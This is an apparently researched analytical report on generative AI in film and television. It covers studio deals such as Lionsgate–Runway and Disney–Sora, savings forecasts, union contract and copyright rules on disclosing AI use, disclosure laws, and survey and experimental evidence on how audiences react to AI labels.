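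Film-makers may find reworking footage more useful than generating a fight from two lines of text. The stuntmen and the camera operator decide every movement, which gives the director much more control than a written prompt. But the production still has to pay them, so it would save less than viewers of the clip probably imagined. The production would also need permission to use the two stars' faces.

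Min saw such launches as marketing. She told Safian in March 2026 that an AI company releases something shocking, lets Hollywood panic, and then offers to work with the people it has upset, according to Masters of Scale. She called this "deliberate by accident". Marketing is a more plausible charge than lying, since ByteDance got publicity regardless of how Robinson made the clip.

### Lionsgate and Runway

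In 2024, Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick* and *The Hunger Games*, made a deal with the AI company Runway. Runway would train a custom version of its video model on the studio's library of more than 20,000 film and television titles, and only Lionsgate could use that version. Lionsgate planned to use it for storyboards before filming and for editing and effects afterwards, according to *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation*. A Lionsgate executive told The Wall Street Journal that it could save "millions and millions of dollars".

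Lionsgate's vice chairman, Michael Burns, told Vulture in 2025 that he could have AI remake one of the studio's action franchises as a PG-13 anime. "Three hours later, I'll have the movie," he said.

A year into the deal, TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate's Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?* reported that none of this was possible. Two people familiar with the project said that Lionsgate's library of 20,000 titles didn't provide enough data for work on that scale, and one said that even Disney's catalogue would be too small. An AI expert told TheWrap that a production can require thousands of different scenes, and that the model needs enough examples to get the muscles, physics and lighting right in each. Google's Veo 3 was trained on far more video, including the whole archive of YouTube, according to TheWrap. The expert said that it still rendered lip movements and muscles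 inconsistently, and it made clips of only eight seconds.

Rights were a problem too. Lionsgate owns *John Wick*, but its star, Keanu Reeves, might have a say in whether a model can be trained on his face. The lawyer Ray Seilie thought studios' legal departments were probably telling them to ask permission first.

Lionsgate replied that it was pursuing AI on "several fronts as planned", that the deal wasn't exclusive, and that it intended to use AI tools before and after filming on several projects. This is consistent with what the companies announced in 2024. The idea of generating whole films with a custom model failed, and its loudest promoter was Burns, a customer. TheWrap's informants saw nothing wrong with Runway's model.

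In 2024 Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, said the company was discussing custom models with other studios. If 20,000 titles were too few, Runway was better placed than any studio to know. We don't know whether it warned Lionsgate, and it didn't respond to TheWrap's request for comment. If Runway knew and kept quiet, that would be a good example of what Min alleged.

Lionsgate and Runway continued their partnership with smaller ambitions. When Lionsgate took a stake in Runway in June 2026, the companies said their first releases would be series of short AI-generated episodes based on Lionsgate franchises that they didn't name, according to *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts* (Chitwood, 2026).

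Some investors seem to have taken the bigger promises seriously. *Lionsgate pushed to sell as market prices it as an AI loser* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the investment firm Anson Funds complained that Lionsgate's shares fell every time an AI company released a new video model. Anson wanted the studio to prove the market wrong or sell itself, so it had a reason to exaggerate the pattern. If the pattern is real, a few seconds of impressive video can change a studio's market value, and AI companies have a strong incentive to choose their clips carefully.

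### Sora 2 and the Disney deal

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described the model as "a big leap forward in controllability" that could follow detailed instructions over several shots while keeping the scene consistent. OpenAI also said the model was better at physics. If a basketball player missed a shot, the ball would now bounce off the backboard, whereas earlier models might have moved it into the hoop. The examples were short clips that OpenAI chose, including one of a figure skater with a cat on her head.

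The team admitted that the model "makes plenty of mistakes" and mostly compared it with earlier models, so it is hard to call any of this a lie. But a film-maker who had only watched the clips could easily have overestimated the product. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, free users got ten-second videos. Subscribers paying $20 a month got 15-second clips at 1280 by 720 pixels, and those paying $200 got up to 25 seconds at 1920 by 1080. A 4K cinema frame (4096 by 2160) has more than four times as many pixels as the $200 version and nearly ten times as many as the $20 version.

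In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for three years and to invest $1 billion in the company, according to Videomaker's *Disney exits $1 billion deal after OpenAI announces the end of Sora*. The licence involved no cash fee, and the deal was entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Fortune covered the agreement under the headline *OpenAI and Disney just ended the 'war' between AI and Hollywood* (Roytburg, 2025).

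The deal was mostly about letting Sora's users make short videos with Disney's characters, not about making films. Disney planned to show some of the videos on Disney+. TheWrap's *RIP Sora* describes misgivings inside the company, which had always controlled its characters tightly. In one line of merchandise, the Disney princesses weren't allowed to look at each other. Some people at Disney worried that leading film-makers would stay away if strangers could put their creations into odd 15-second clips.

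Sora's app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal's figures, reported that the number of users fell from about a million to about 500,000 and that the app cost OpenAI roughly $1 million a day. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Disney reportedly learned of the closure less than an hour before the public did. The Disney deal ended too, and a source told Axios that no money had changed hands.

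OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to "concentrate our compute" on automated researchers and companies, as quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. Boing Boing thought OpenAI had realised Sora would never make a profit. Tangermann, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, agreed with Altman that the main reason was a shortage of computing power, and played down the costs and the copyright claims. These explanations are compatible, since OpenAI had a limited number of chips and could earn more by using them for coding and business products. The Disney deal may have been in trouble anyway. Michael Traube, a lawyer, thought the two sides had probably never agreed final terms, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown*.

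Some critics think Hollywood was never the real customer. *Hollywood Gets AI-curious*, by massiveflux, quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who argues that AI companies make art tools to create buzz. He reasons that illustrators earn so little that replacing them all would save almost nothing. The theory fits the way Sora 2 arrived, but $1 million a day is a lot to pay for buzz, and OpenAI had also hoped to build a social network around the app.

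People lost interest in the Sora app, and OpenAI found a better use for its computers, but none of this establishes that Sora 2 failed to do what OpenAI had claimed. OpenAI closed the app less than seven months after launching it, and an animated feature can take three years, so film-makers risk losing a tool partway through a production.

### Critterz

The makers of *Critterz*, an animated feature about woodland creatures, ran into this problem. They had planned it as a real-world test of generative AI in professional film-making, with a premiere at Cannes and a worldwide release in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI backs "Critterz" to show generative AI can deliver*. They put the budget at under $30 million and hoped to finish in about nine months, compared with about three years for traditional animation.

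The film missed its Cannes premiere in May 2026. Bloomberg's *AI Film 'Critterz' Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026) reported that the producers were looking for a new AI partner and a distributor, and now planned to release the film in the first quarter of 2027. Counting back nine months from Cannes puts the start of the schedule around August 2025, 17 to 19 months before the new release date. That is about twice as long as promised and about half the traditional three years. The comparison is rough because a finished film may wait months for a distributor.

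The Next Web's *Sora shutdown leaves Critterz at the Cannes market without its model* attributes the film's delay partly to the loss of Sora, which the makers had used to generate sequences. That seems right, but it may not fully explain the delay. Sora's app and website closed on 26 April, less than a month before the Cannes festival, and software developers were due to keep access until 24 September. A nearly finished film should have survived this. The producers didn't disclose what they were using instead.

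It is also unclear who made this promise. The film's makers say that OpenAI neither finances nor produces it, according to hi-tech.ua's *Sora let Hollywood down*. But Chad Nelson, one of its producers, is a creative strategist at OpenAI, and the film was supposed to show what OpenAI's tools could do. Another producer, James Richardson, wouldn't confirm the budget, so outsiders can't check the promised saving. The nine-month schedule was optimistic, and the film missed it partly because of OpenAI.

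### Forecasts of savings

Commentators often quote a forecast that generative AI could cut the cost of film and television by 30%, usually crediting the bank Morgan Stanley. They rarely give the assumptions behind it, which almost entirely determine the result. The overall saving is the share of the budget that AI affects multiplied by the percentage it cuts from that share. If AI halves the costs it affects, those costs must make up 60% of the budget for the overall saving to reach 30%. If it halves only the cost of visual effects, and these are a fifth of the budget, it saves 10%.

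Several industry veterans doubted in June 2025 that AI could cut enough of a production's costs. In *TV and movies are so expensive to produce* (Lake, 2025), Jennifer Turner, a former television executive at Sony, said costs had soared because streaming companies were paying more for stories and stars and making bigger productions. Rob Rosenberg, formerly of the television network Showtime, said some streaming companies had won projects by paying ten times what they needed to. Cheaper effects don't lower a star's fee, although quicker filming might. Rosenberg also said the industry had yet to produce "proofs of concept that would cause everyone to dive in".

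By July 2026 Netflix had reported that it made the 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage in *The American Experiment* at half the usual cost. But it didn't also make the footage the traditional way, so the saving must rest on an estimate of what that would have cost. Netflix had also just bought an AI company, InterPositive, and had good reason to present the results favourably. Some of the benefit won't appear as a saving, because a production may use AI to include a battle it would otherwise have cut, making a bigger programme for the same money.

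Other productions give less support to the 30% figure. Connie He thought her AI-assisted short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* had probably cost more than traditional animation. Doug Liman's *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*, which he calls "the first fully-generated, studio-quality AI feature film", cost $70 million. According to massiveflux, stars including Gal Gadot and Casey Affleck acted in what was essentially a large grey box, and a Reddit user joked that the film hadn't even saved money. We can't tell whether it did without knowing what a conventional version would have cost.

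Some sellers have become more candid. In *The Real AI Revolution in Hollywood Isn't on Screen*, Lai (2026), a Google Cloud executive, wrote that major studios had found the value of AI "deceptively difficult" to unlock. He blamed the studios' fragmented computer systems and recommended AI agents that could coordinate work across them. Google Cloud sells AI and cloud services, so it could profit from that advice, but Lai was still admitting that buying an AI tool doesn't by itself save a studio much money.

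### What video models could do by late 2026

Most of these promises date from 2024 and 2025. The tools have improved a great deal since, and some claims that were false then may now be true.

Files have become easier to edit. On 13 November 2026 Runway added another company's tool, LTX Alphagen, which makes a matte from any video and returns the cut-out figure separately, according to Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog*. It can deliver the result in ProRes, a format that professional editors use. An artist can now keep a generated figure and replace the sky without tracing the figure by hand, if the matte is as good as Runway claims.

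Keeping a face consistent no longer requires a model trained on a studio's whole library. Runway's *Research Papers* describes a system, published in July 2026, that turns a single picture into a talking character with matching lip, eye and head movements. It generates each frame in 37 milliseconds, within the roughly 42 available at film's 24 frames per second, so the character can answer a person live. Runway built the system for conversation, and its characters can't necessarily act. But Google's much larger model was still getting lip movement wrong in 2025, among other things.

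Runway's GWM Worlds 2, released as a research preview in September 2026, generates continuous video with sound while the user steers the camera and types instructions. By comparison, Sora 2's best clips stopped after 25 seconds. Runway's model produces only 720p video, the same resolution as Sora's $20 version, so a film-maker might use it to plan a scene but probably wouldn't show its output in a cinema.

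Runway now also offers models from several competitors. In 2025 Jonathan Yunger, chief executive of the AI studio Arcana Labs, told TheWrap that professional work needs "an ecosystem" of models because each has different strengths. Lionsgate's original plan to rely on one custom model already looks dated.

These are mostly Runway's own descriptions of what it sells, and they omit how many attempts a usable shot takes. Finished films are better evidence. According to Inquisitr, CBS News called *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, the film the Academy kept out of the animation race, the first major theatrical release of a fully AI feature. So the tools can now produce a whole film that a cinema will show. This one consists of vignettes, though, which probably made continuity easier than in a story that follows the same few characters for 90 minutes.

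The film also took about 46 person-years of ordinary full-time work, if all 31 people worked the year of 60-hour weeks that its director described. That may be very little for an animated feature, but it is far more than Burns's three hours.

Arcana Labs has chosen a more limited approach for its own family film, *The Furry Wild West*. It announced in August 2026 that it would use AI only for animation, according to *AI Studio Arcana Labs to Produce Family Animated Feature* (Cheng, 2026). Yunger had said a year earlier that even models trained on real people lose something of an actor's performance.

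## What contracts, copyright and law require people to disclose

Arcana Labs chose to tell the public that AI would animate *The Furry Wild West*. No general American law requires a film company to tell its audience about AI use. People in the business do have duties to disclose it, but mostly to an employer, a union or a government office.

An example can show what each of these duties covers. Suppose a screenwriter working for a Hollywood studio asks ChatGPT to draft a scene of a couple arguing on a street in Lisbon, then rewrites about half of it. The studio films the actors in Los Angeles, and a VFX company uses a video generator to put the street behind them.

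| Rule | Who must tell whom | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' contract: writer uses AI | Writer asks the studio for consent | No set penalty |
| Writers' contract: studio supplies AI text | Studio tells the writer | Arbitration, no set penalty |
| Performers' contract: synthetic performer | Producer tells the union, then bargains | Damages that can exceed a human's pay |
| Directors' contract: AI in creative elements | Producer consults the director | Arbitration |
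| Copyright registration | Applicant tells the Copyright Office | Loss of the registration, or a fine for lying |
| New York advertising law | Advertiser tells the audience | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later breach |
| California AI Transparency Act | AI company marks the files its system generates | $5,000 per breach per day |
| EU AI Act: deepfakes | Whoever used the AI tells the audience | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

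### Writers and studios

The Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA) is the contract between the WGA and the studios. Its rules on generative AI are in Article 72, which the two sides agreed to at the end of the 2023 strike. The definition of generative AI in the WGA's 2023 memorandum of agreement excludes "traditional AI" of the kind VFX artists use.

Under the article, a writer "must obtain the Company's consent before using GAI" (generative AI), with no exception for research or brainstorming. Read literally, this means the screenwriter needed permission before asking ChatGPT for anything, even the name of a Lisbon tram stop. Studios can relax this requirement through their own policies, which writers must also follow. The WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, warns that companies may have different policies on loading a script into an outside model and advises writers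 to check with their employer.

If a writer gets consent, the MBA treats the scene as the writer's own literary material, including any sentences that came from ChatGPT, so the writer's pay and credit don't suffer. Article 72 doesn't extend this protection to a writer who didn't ask, and the studio could reasonably call the secret use a breach of contract. But a studio that is asked may refuse, or may expect the script sooner, as half of the Indian screenwriters in the Ormax survey said producers now did.

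This makes Min's charge against writers more serious in one respect. If most screenwriters do talk to a chatbot, those working under the MBA who never asked for consent are hiding a breach of contract as well as something their colleagues dislike. The duty is weaker for a "spec" script, which a writer produces without an employer and hopes to sell. The writer has no company to ask while writing it, although a studio that buys the script can apply its AI policy to the purchase.

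The studio's own duty to disclose applies only when it gives a writer unpublished text that generative AI produced and tells the writer to base a script on it. The WGA describes the duty more broadly. *Artificial Intelligence*, a guild page updated in November 2026, says companies must disclose AI in any materials they give a writer, and the members' guide extends this to AI-generated notes.

The text of Article 72 doesn't clearly support the guild's reading. If an executive pastes ChatGPT's criticisms of the Lisbon scene into an email, the notes are about a script that already exists, so a studio could argue that they aren't the basis for it. The article also doesn't require a studio to tell a writer that it had a chatbot summarize the script. According to Barmack, people in Hollywood were doing that with nearly every script by August 2025.

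Studios have a financial reason to keep quiet about AI drafts. In one example in the contract, a company gives a writer a complete AI-generated screenplay and asks for a rewrite. The company must pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus a supplement, because the contract treats the writer as having started from nothing. The AI draft doesn't reduce the writer's credit either. A company that passed the draft off as a person's work might get away with paying only for a rewrite.

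Article 72 sets no penalty, so the WGA would have to use the MBA's ordinary grievance and arbitration procedure. It would also need evidence that a document came from a chatbot. The guild asks members who encounter AI at work to contact its research department, so enforcement depends heavily on what writers notice and are willing to report.

If the WGA asks, each studio must also meet with it at least twice a year to discuss how the studio uses generative AI and plans to use it. These meetings are subject to confidentiality agreements, so the WGA may know a good deal about AI in the studios that it can't tell the public, or perhaps even its members.

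The WGA's 2026 memorandum of agreement, which runs until May 2030, keeps these terms and adds one on AI training. A studio must notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to an unaffiliated AI company, but only if the company pays for the licence and is training a commercial system that is open to the public and creates new outputs. A studio that trains a model in-house doesn't have to notify the guild. Lionsgate's original deal with Runway probably wouldn't have required notice either, since only Lionsgate could use the custom model. The guild can ask to discuss payment for writers, again in confidence, but the clause doesn't guarantee them any.

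None of this covers the Lisbon street, because the WGA's contract concerns written material. Studio policies may cover it instead. NBCUniversal's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), a one-page attachment for Canadian productions, requires written approval from the studio before anyone uses a generative tool. Anyone who plans to use one, or already has, must immediately tell the line producer (who manages the budget and daily operations) or the studio's lawyer. An employee who generated the street would have to report it, and so would an outside VFX company if its contract included similar terms, such as Netflix's guidance for partners.

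### Performers and directors

SAG-AFTRA's members ratified a four-year contract in 2026 with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reported. The union promoted its new guardrails on "synthetic performers", which the contract now calls "Synthetics", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), respectively. The ATA summary defines a Synthetic as a character made with generative AI that gives the clear impression of being a human performer and plays a role for which no human performer was hired. The definition excludes characters that are recognisable as a particular real performer or voiced by a human.

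Producers already had to notify the union and bargain with it before using a Synthetic, and the new contract sets a strict timetable for doing so. They also agree that they don't intend to give a human role to a Synthetic unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, even compared with a digital replica of a real performer. Saving on wages would presumably not count as value to the film, though the summary is unclear on this.

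The definition leaves a fairly large gap. A generated character with a human voice isn't a Synthetic, so the definition wouldn't cover the characters in *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which used human voice actors throughout. In the Lisbon example, the two leads are human, so the rule matters only if the VFX company also generated people walking down the street. Even then, a producer could argue that a passer-by with no lines isn't playing a "role".

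The penalty is stronger than the WGA's. If a producer breaks these promises, SAG-AFTRA can go to arbitration and seek more than the wage a human would have earned. A penalty equal to the wage would do little to deter producers. If, hypothetically, a part pays $10,000 and the union discovers half of all hidden Synthetics, a producer who hides one saves $10,000 and expects to pay only $5,000 in damages. Damages would have to exceed $20,000 before hiding a Synthetic lost the producer money on average, ignoring what the Synthetic cost to make.

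For digital replicas, the contract relies on consent, and asking for consent tells the actor that a replica is planned. Actors used to find out anyway when someone scanned them, but producers can now build a replica from the film's ordinary footage. The Association of Talent Agents reports that the new contract gives these "no scan" replicas the same protection. The contract also closes an exception that let studios use replicas for dubbing without the actors' consent. If the Lisbon film starts shooting in or after July 2027, the studio will need the actors' consent to make replicas of them speak Portuguese.

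A producer who wants to scan an actor must have a business reason it can state, but doesn't have to state it automatically. SAG-AFTRA's clause on AI training closely follows the WGA's and provides for notice to the union and, on request, confidential talks.

The 2023 Directors Guild of America (DGA) contract bars employers from using generative AI on creative elements without consulting the director or another member whose work the contract covers. Under this rule, the studio would have to discuss the generated street with the film's director, who could object to it but not veto it. A producer couldn't hold that discussion without knowing that the VFX company had generated the street. The DGA has negotiated changes to the contract for a term beginning on 1 July 2026. The law firm Jackson Lewis lists expanded notice and consent requirements among the themes that the unions' agreements share.

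### What copyright makes studios write down

Films are valuable mainly because their owners can stop other people from copying them. In the United States, the Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship", which courts have read to require a human author. In the leading case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had applied to register a picture with his software as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. The court reasoned that the Act measures copyright by the author's lifetime, lets a surviving spouse or children inherit rights and requires a signature for a transfer, which would make little sense if the author were a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026.

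Few film-makers would name a machine as the sole author, so the harder question for them is how much a person must contribute to claim copyright. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control over the result to count as its author, partly because the same prompt can produce many different pictures. A person who edits the output, or selects and arranges pieces of it, can claim copyright in that contribution. Someone who takes ideas from a chatbot but writes every word still holds the copyright in the whole text.

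Jason Allen's lawsuit against the Copyright Office tests this view of prompts. Allen entered at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. The Office refused to register it because he wouldn't disclaim the parts Midjourney generated. In September 2024, he asked a federal court in Colorado to overturn the refusal. A ruling for Allen would make it easier for studios to copyright generated images, and therefore to be open about using them.

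When a studio applies to register a film or script, it must disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial. The Copyright Office's 2023 guidance tells applicants to describe what the human authors created and to exclude the generated parts from the claim. For the Lisbon scene, the studio would claim the screenwriter's rewriting and the actors' filmed performances, and exclude the surviving ChatGPT text and the generated street if they are more than trivial. An applicant who learns of such material later should correct the record.

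The Copyright Office can cancel a registration that leaves this out. A court can also disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information that would have led the Office to refuse it. The owner of an American work normally needs a registration before suing anyone for copying it, so either outcome could be costly for a studio that sues over a successful film. Knowingly making a false statement about an important fact is also an offence, but the maximum fine is $2,500, which is trivial for a studio.

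A studio has good reason to keep prompts, drafts and layered image files, which may be the only proof of what people contributed. It also has a reason not to publicize its use of AI. If a director says publicly that AI made a street in the film, anyone who copies that street can quote the director in court. The exclusion of AI material from the studio's copyright claim may appear in the Copyright Office's public catalogue, so viewers could sometimes find it, though they probably wouldn't learn which shots it referred to.

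Copyright gives studios little reason to hide an AI-generated background, because the film as a whole keeps its copyright even if the background has none, and few people would want to copy the background. A studio has much more to lose if AI designed a character the studio hopes to sell as a toy. That may be one reason studios talk more freely about using AI for crowds, battles and wide shots than for characters or scripts.

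Copyright also helps to explain the writers' contract. Abramovitch, of the law firm Gowling WLG, suggested in 2023 that studios might have found a way to use AI in scriptwriting and still own the result, by having human writers revise the AI's output. The MBA also lets a studio reject any use of AI that could weaken its copyright. Under the contract, a line that ChatGPT wrote and the screenwriter kept with the studio's consent is the writer's literary material for pay and credit, but the Copyright Office may still classify it as machine-written for registration.

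The unions have been more active in separate cases about whether AI companies may train their models on copyrighted work without permission. SAG-AFTRA, the DGA and both branches of the WGA filed briefs in *The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI* in late October 2026, so that dispute was still open. The WGA has also supported bills that would make AI developers tell copyright owners what they trained on. Writers might then find out that a model was trained on an old script, but audiences still wouldn't know which scripts a model had helped to write.

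### What the law gives audiences

New York has the most direct American rule on synthetic performers, but it covers only advertisements. From June 2026, anyone who produces an advertisement they know contains a synthetic performer must disclose this conspicuously. The state's definition is similar to SAG-AFTRA's and covers a digital figure that seems to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real performer. The rule doesn't apply to audio advertisements, or to AI used only to translate a human performer's speech.

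It also has an exception for advertisements for films, television programmes and other expressive works, as long as the synthetic performer appears in the advertisement much as it does in the work. A perfume company must therefore label a generated model in its advertisement, but a studio that puts the Lisbon scene in a trailer needn't label the generated passers-by, even if they count as performers.

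California's AI Transparency Act applies to AI companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. The legislature moved the act's start date from January to August 2026. These companies must put a hidden mark identifying the company and the system in the images, video and audio their systems create. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. The law doesn't cover text, so it doesn't apply to the screenwriter's use of ChatGPT.

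If the VFX company used one of these large generators, the Lisbon street would carry a hidden mark when it reached the artist. The artist would then crop it, adjust its colour and combine it with the actors, which might remove the mark. California's law doesn't require the artist to preserve the mark or tell anyone about it. The law also exempts services that offer only films, television or games their users didn't make. It may help a studio check what a contractor delivered, but it does very little for cinema audiences.

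The EU AI Act comes closest to giving the public a right to know when a film uses AI. Its labelling duties apply from 2 August 2026, although the European Commission had proposed giving providers of generators already on the market more time to start marking their output. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a "deepfake" must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A convincing image of a Lisbon street may well qualify because Lisbon is a real place, but an invented planet would not.

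The Act makes allowances for work that is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, but the maker must still disclose that such material exists, in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A line in the credits seems the obvious solution, and an opening credit would be safer than a closing one because the Act requires disclosure no later than the viewer's first exposure to the content. The duty can reach an American production whose AI output people see in Europe, but it is unclear whether the studio or the VFX company would have to make the disclosure.

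The screenwriter doesn't have to disclose AI use to European audiences. For text, the duty to disclose covers only material published to inform the public on matters of public interest, which doesn't include a couple's argument in a film. Even for text it covers, the duty lapses if a person reviews the text and takes editorial responsibility.

Even the European rule might not tell curious viewers all they want to know. A filmmaker can comply by disclosing that a film contains generated images, without naming the shots or the software. Viewers who suspect a breach can complain to a national authority, but it would have to investigate what happened inside a VFX company, perhaps on another continent. Machine-learning tools that clean up dialogue or trace figures wouldn't normally create deepfakes. In Europe too, filmmakers could legally keep quiet about much of the AI use that Min described.

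American unions have supported more public disclosure of AI use than their contracts require. WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* records the union's support for a 2023 Senate bill to label any content made with AI. WGA West endorsed the Protecting Consumers From Deceptive AI Act, introduced in April 2026, which would help develop technical standards for identifying and labelling AI-generated content. A broad labelling law could be awkward for WGA members, because it might reveal that a writer had used ChatGPT with the studio's consent.

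### Voluntary labels

In August 2026, Kathleen Kennedy's group proposed the label "Human Generative Workflows" for work under close human control. The proposal is mainly about vocabulary. It would let a studio say more than "we used AI" without inviting comparison with a film made by typing prompts. Connie He's *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, whose team animated the frames before AI restyled them, seems to fit the label.

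The category could also suit studios' lawyers, because close human control is roughly what the Copyright Office looks for. A studio that documented this control for a label would also be collecting evidence for its copyright claim. But "close" is a matter of judgement, and a studio would have an interest in interpreting it generously. The Lisbon street might qualify if an artist chose the camera angle, repainted the shop fronts and rejected 40 versions, but it's less clear that it should if the artist accepted the third version and added some blur.

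Another idea is to rate films for AI use, much as age ratings warn of violence, but choosing a scale is difficult. If one generated shot earns a film the label "contains AI", the Lisbon film gets the same label as *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, in which AI generated every image. A rating based on minutes of AI footage would distinguish the two, but it would miss a chatbot's contribution to the script. Two seconds of a fabricated face in a documentary can also matter more than ten minutes of generated sky. Separate grades for writing, performance and images would be fairer, but much harder to fit on a poster.

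Some film-makers announce that they used no AI. The credits of the 2024 horror film *Heretic* state that no generative AI was used in making it, and those of the Apple series *Pluribus* state that humans made the show. The *Heretic* statement is riskier because the producers must know what every contractor did. Suppose a film has 1,500 effects shots and each shot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing generative AI that nobody reported (again, invented figures). The chance that none of the 1,500 shots contains any is 0.999^1500, or about 22%, so a producer who honestly certified the film as free of generative AI would probably be wrong.

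This is the best argument that disclosure is impractical, and it gets stronger as software companies add generative features to ordinary editing programs. A studio that published an incomplete list of its AI uses might face more anger than one that published nothing, because critics could call every omission a lie.

The argument is much stronger against promises of "no AI" than against disclosure. A producer has to know how every part of a film was made to certify that it contains no generative AI, but needs to know of only one AI-generated background to write "AI generated some of the backgrounds". Studios are already collecting more of this information. Netflix asks its partners for it, NBCUniversal requires crew to report it, and an honest copyright application depends on it. The Archival Producers Alliance's guidelines for documentaries go further, recommending that filmmakers log generated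 material and tell the audience about it. A feature film would have many more shots to log, but its crew already tracks each effects shot by number and could add a column for whether it used a generative tool.

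## What disclosure costs with audiences and colleagues

A studio that recorded which shots used a generative tool could still decide not to publish the record. The usual explanation is that viewers dislike AI and people in the business think less of anyone who uses it. Both are partly true, but viewers' dislike is stronger in surveys than in most experiments, and it depends heavily on what the AI did.

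### What viewers tell pollsters

Americans are more often uncomfortable than comfortable with most uses of AI in film and television, according to *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026), by the entertainment data company Luminate. About a third were indifferent about each use. Comfortable respondents outnumbered uncomfortable ones for sound effects (by 11 percentage points), visual effects (10), animation (7) and dubbing (2). Replacing actors with digital replicas or synthetic performers bothered people most. The crowds and battles that Netflix chose to mention to its shareholders are among the uses that viewers tolerate.

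The market research firm NRG got similar answers in a survey with TheWrap in early 2026. Some 56% of people said AI actors would never be as good as human ones, and 7% said they already were. Almost three in five thought it unacceptable for a studio to release a film whose script an AI had written from scratch. But when NRG asked whether AI would change people's interest in different kinds of entertainment, the most common answer tended to be that it would make no difference. A script written from scratch by AI is also an extreme case, and someone who objects to that may not mind a screenwriter asking ChatGPT for the name of a tram stop.

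NRG gathered more data for TheWrap's November 2026 article on Generation Z, people born from the late 1990s to the early 2010s. In *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*, Cheng (2026) describes Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old who thought an animated scene in Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* looked AI-generated and found it "really off-putting". Фильм Про's *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»* ("Generation Z against 'AI slop'"), a Russian summary, reports that nearly two-thirds of NRG's Generation Z respondents thought it unacceptable to create main characters with AI. Yet 39% had some interest in films with AI elements, a higher share than among millennials or Generation X, and they were more willing to accept AI in colour correction and effects.

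Young people's views of AI also differ by age. In Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026), more 13- to 17-year-olds said AI would increase their interest in a film or show than said it would reduce it. People aged 18 to 24 were far more negative, and the two groups differed by 58 points on AI-scripted films and television. That gap is surprisingly large for neighbouring age groups, but a study from the University of California, Los Angeles points the same way. Stevenson's *How are young people redefining modern filmmaking?* (2026) reports that 27.4% of its 19-year-olds responded to the rise of AI with "doom", while 44.2% of those aged 10 to 13 found it fascinating. The enthusiasm of the youngest may not last, since Luminate found that their interest in AI-written films and shows fell sharply during 2025.

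Pollsters tend to conclude that studios should be open about using AI. Advanced Television's *Audiences' top AI concern is blurred reality* (2026) reports a late 2025 survey by Hub Entertainment Research in which people's acceptance of AI depended heavily on how a company used it and how transparent it was about that use. NRG likewise predicted that studios that explain their use clearly would have an advantage. But people who say they value honesty may still rate work lower when its maker discloses using AI.

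### The same work with and without an AI label

Researchers can test this by asking people to rate the same work and telling only a randomly chosen group that AI was involved. Any systematic difference in the ratings must come from the label.

Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans tested 16 times how mentioning AI affects ratings of creative writing from ChatGPT, using 27,491 participants in all. Mentioning AI lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A story that would otherwise have earned 7 out of 10 would get about 6.6. The researchers tried making the AI seem more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing they tried reliably reduced the penalty. Their paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, reports that writing done with AI's help also got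 lower ratings, and that readers gave lower ratings because the writing seemed less authentic.

These experiments ended in June 2024, and some later results are milder. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words with a human label, an AI label or no author line. The labels made no systematic difference to the average ratings. But if the groups were equal in size, each had only about 85 readers, so the experiment would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. The result doesn't rule out a penalty as small as Berg's may have been.

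The experiment closest to film-making also found no penalty for disclosure. In *The reel deal?*, Crosby and McKenzie (2025) showed 500 Americans AI-generated film pitches, each with a synopsis, a director and a cast, and told half the participants that AI had generated them. Those who were told expected to enjoy the films about as much as those who weren't, and were about as likely to watch them. In a later article, *Generative AI use won't stop films from winning an Oscar*, Crosby and McKenzie cautioned that participants were judging ideas and probably assumed that humans would make the films. The result is therefore most relevant to a writer who brainstorms with a chatbot, and much less relevant to a film with an AI-generated lead actor.

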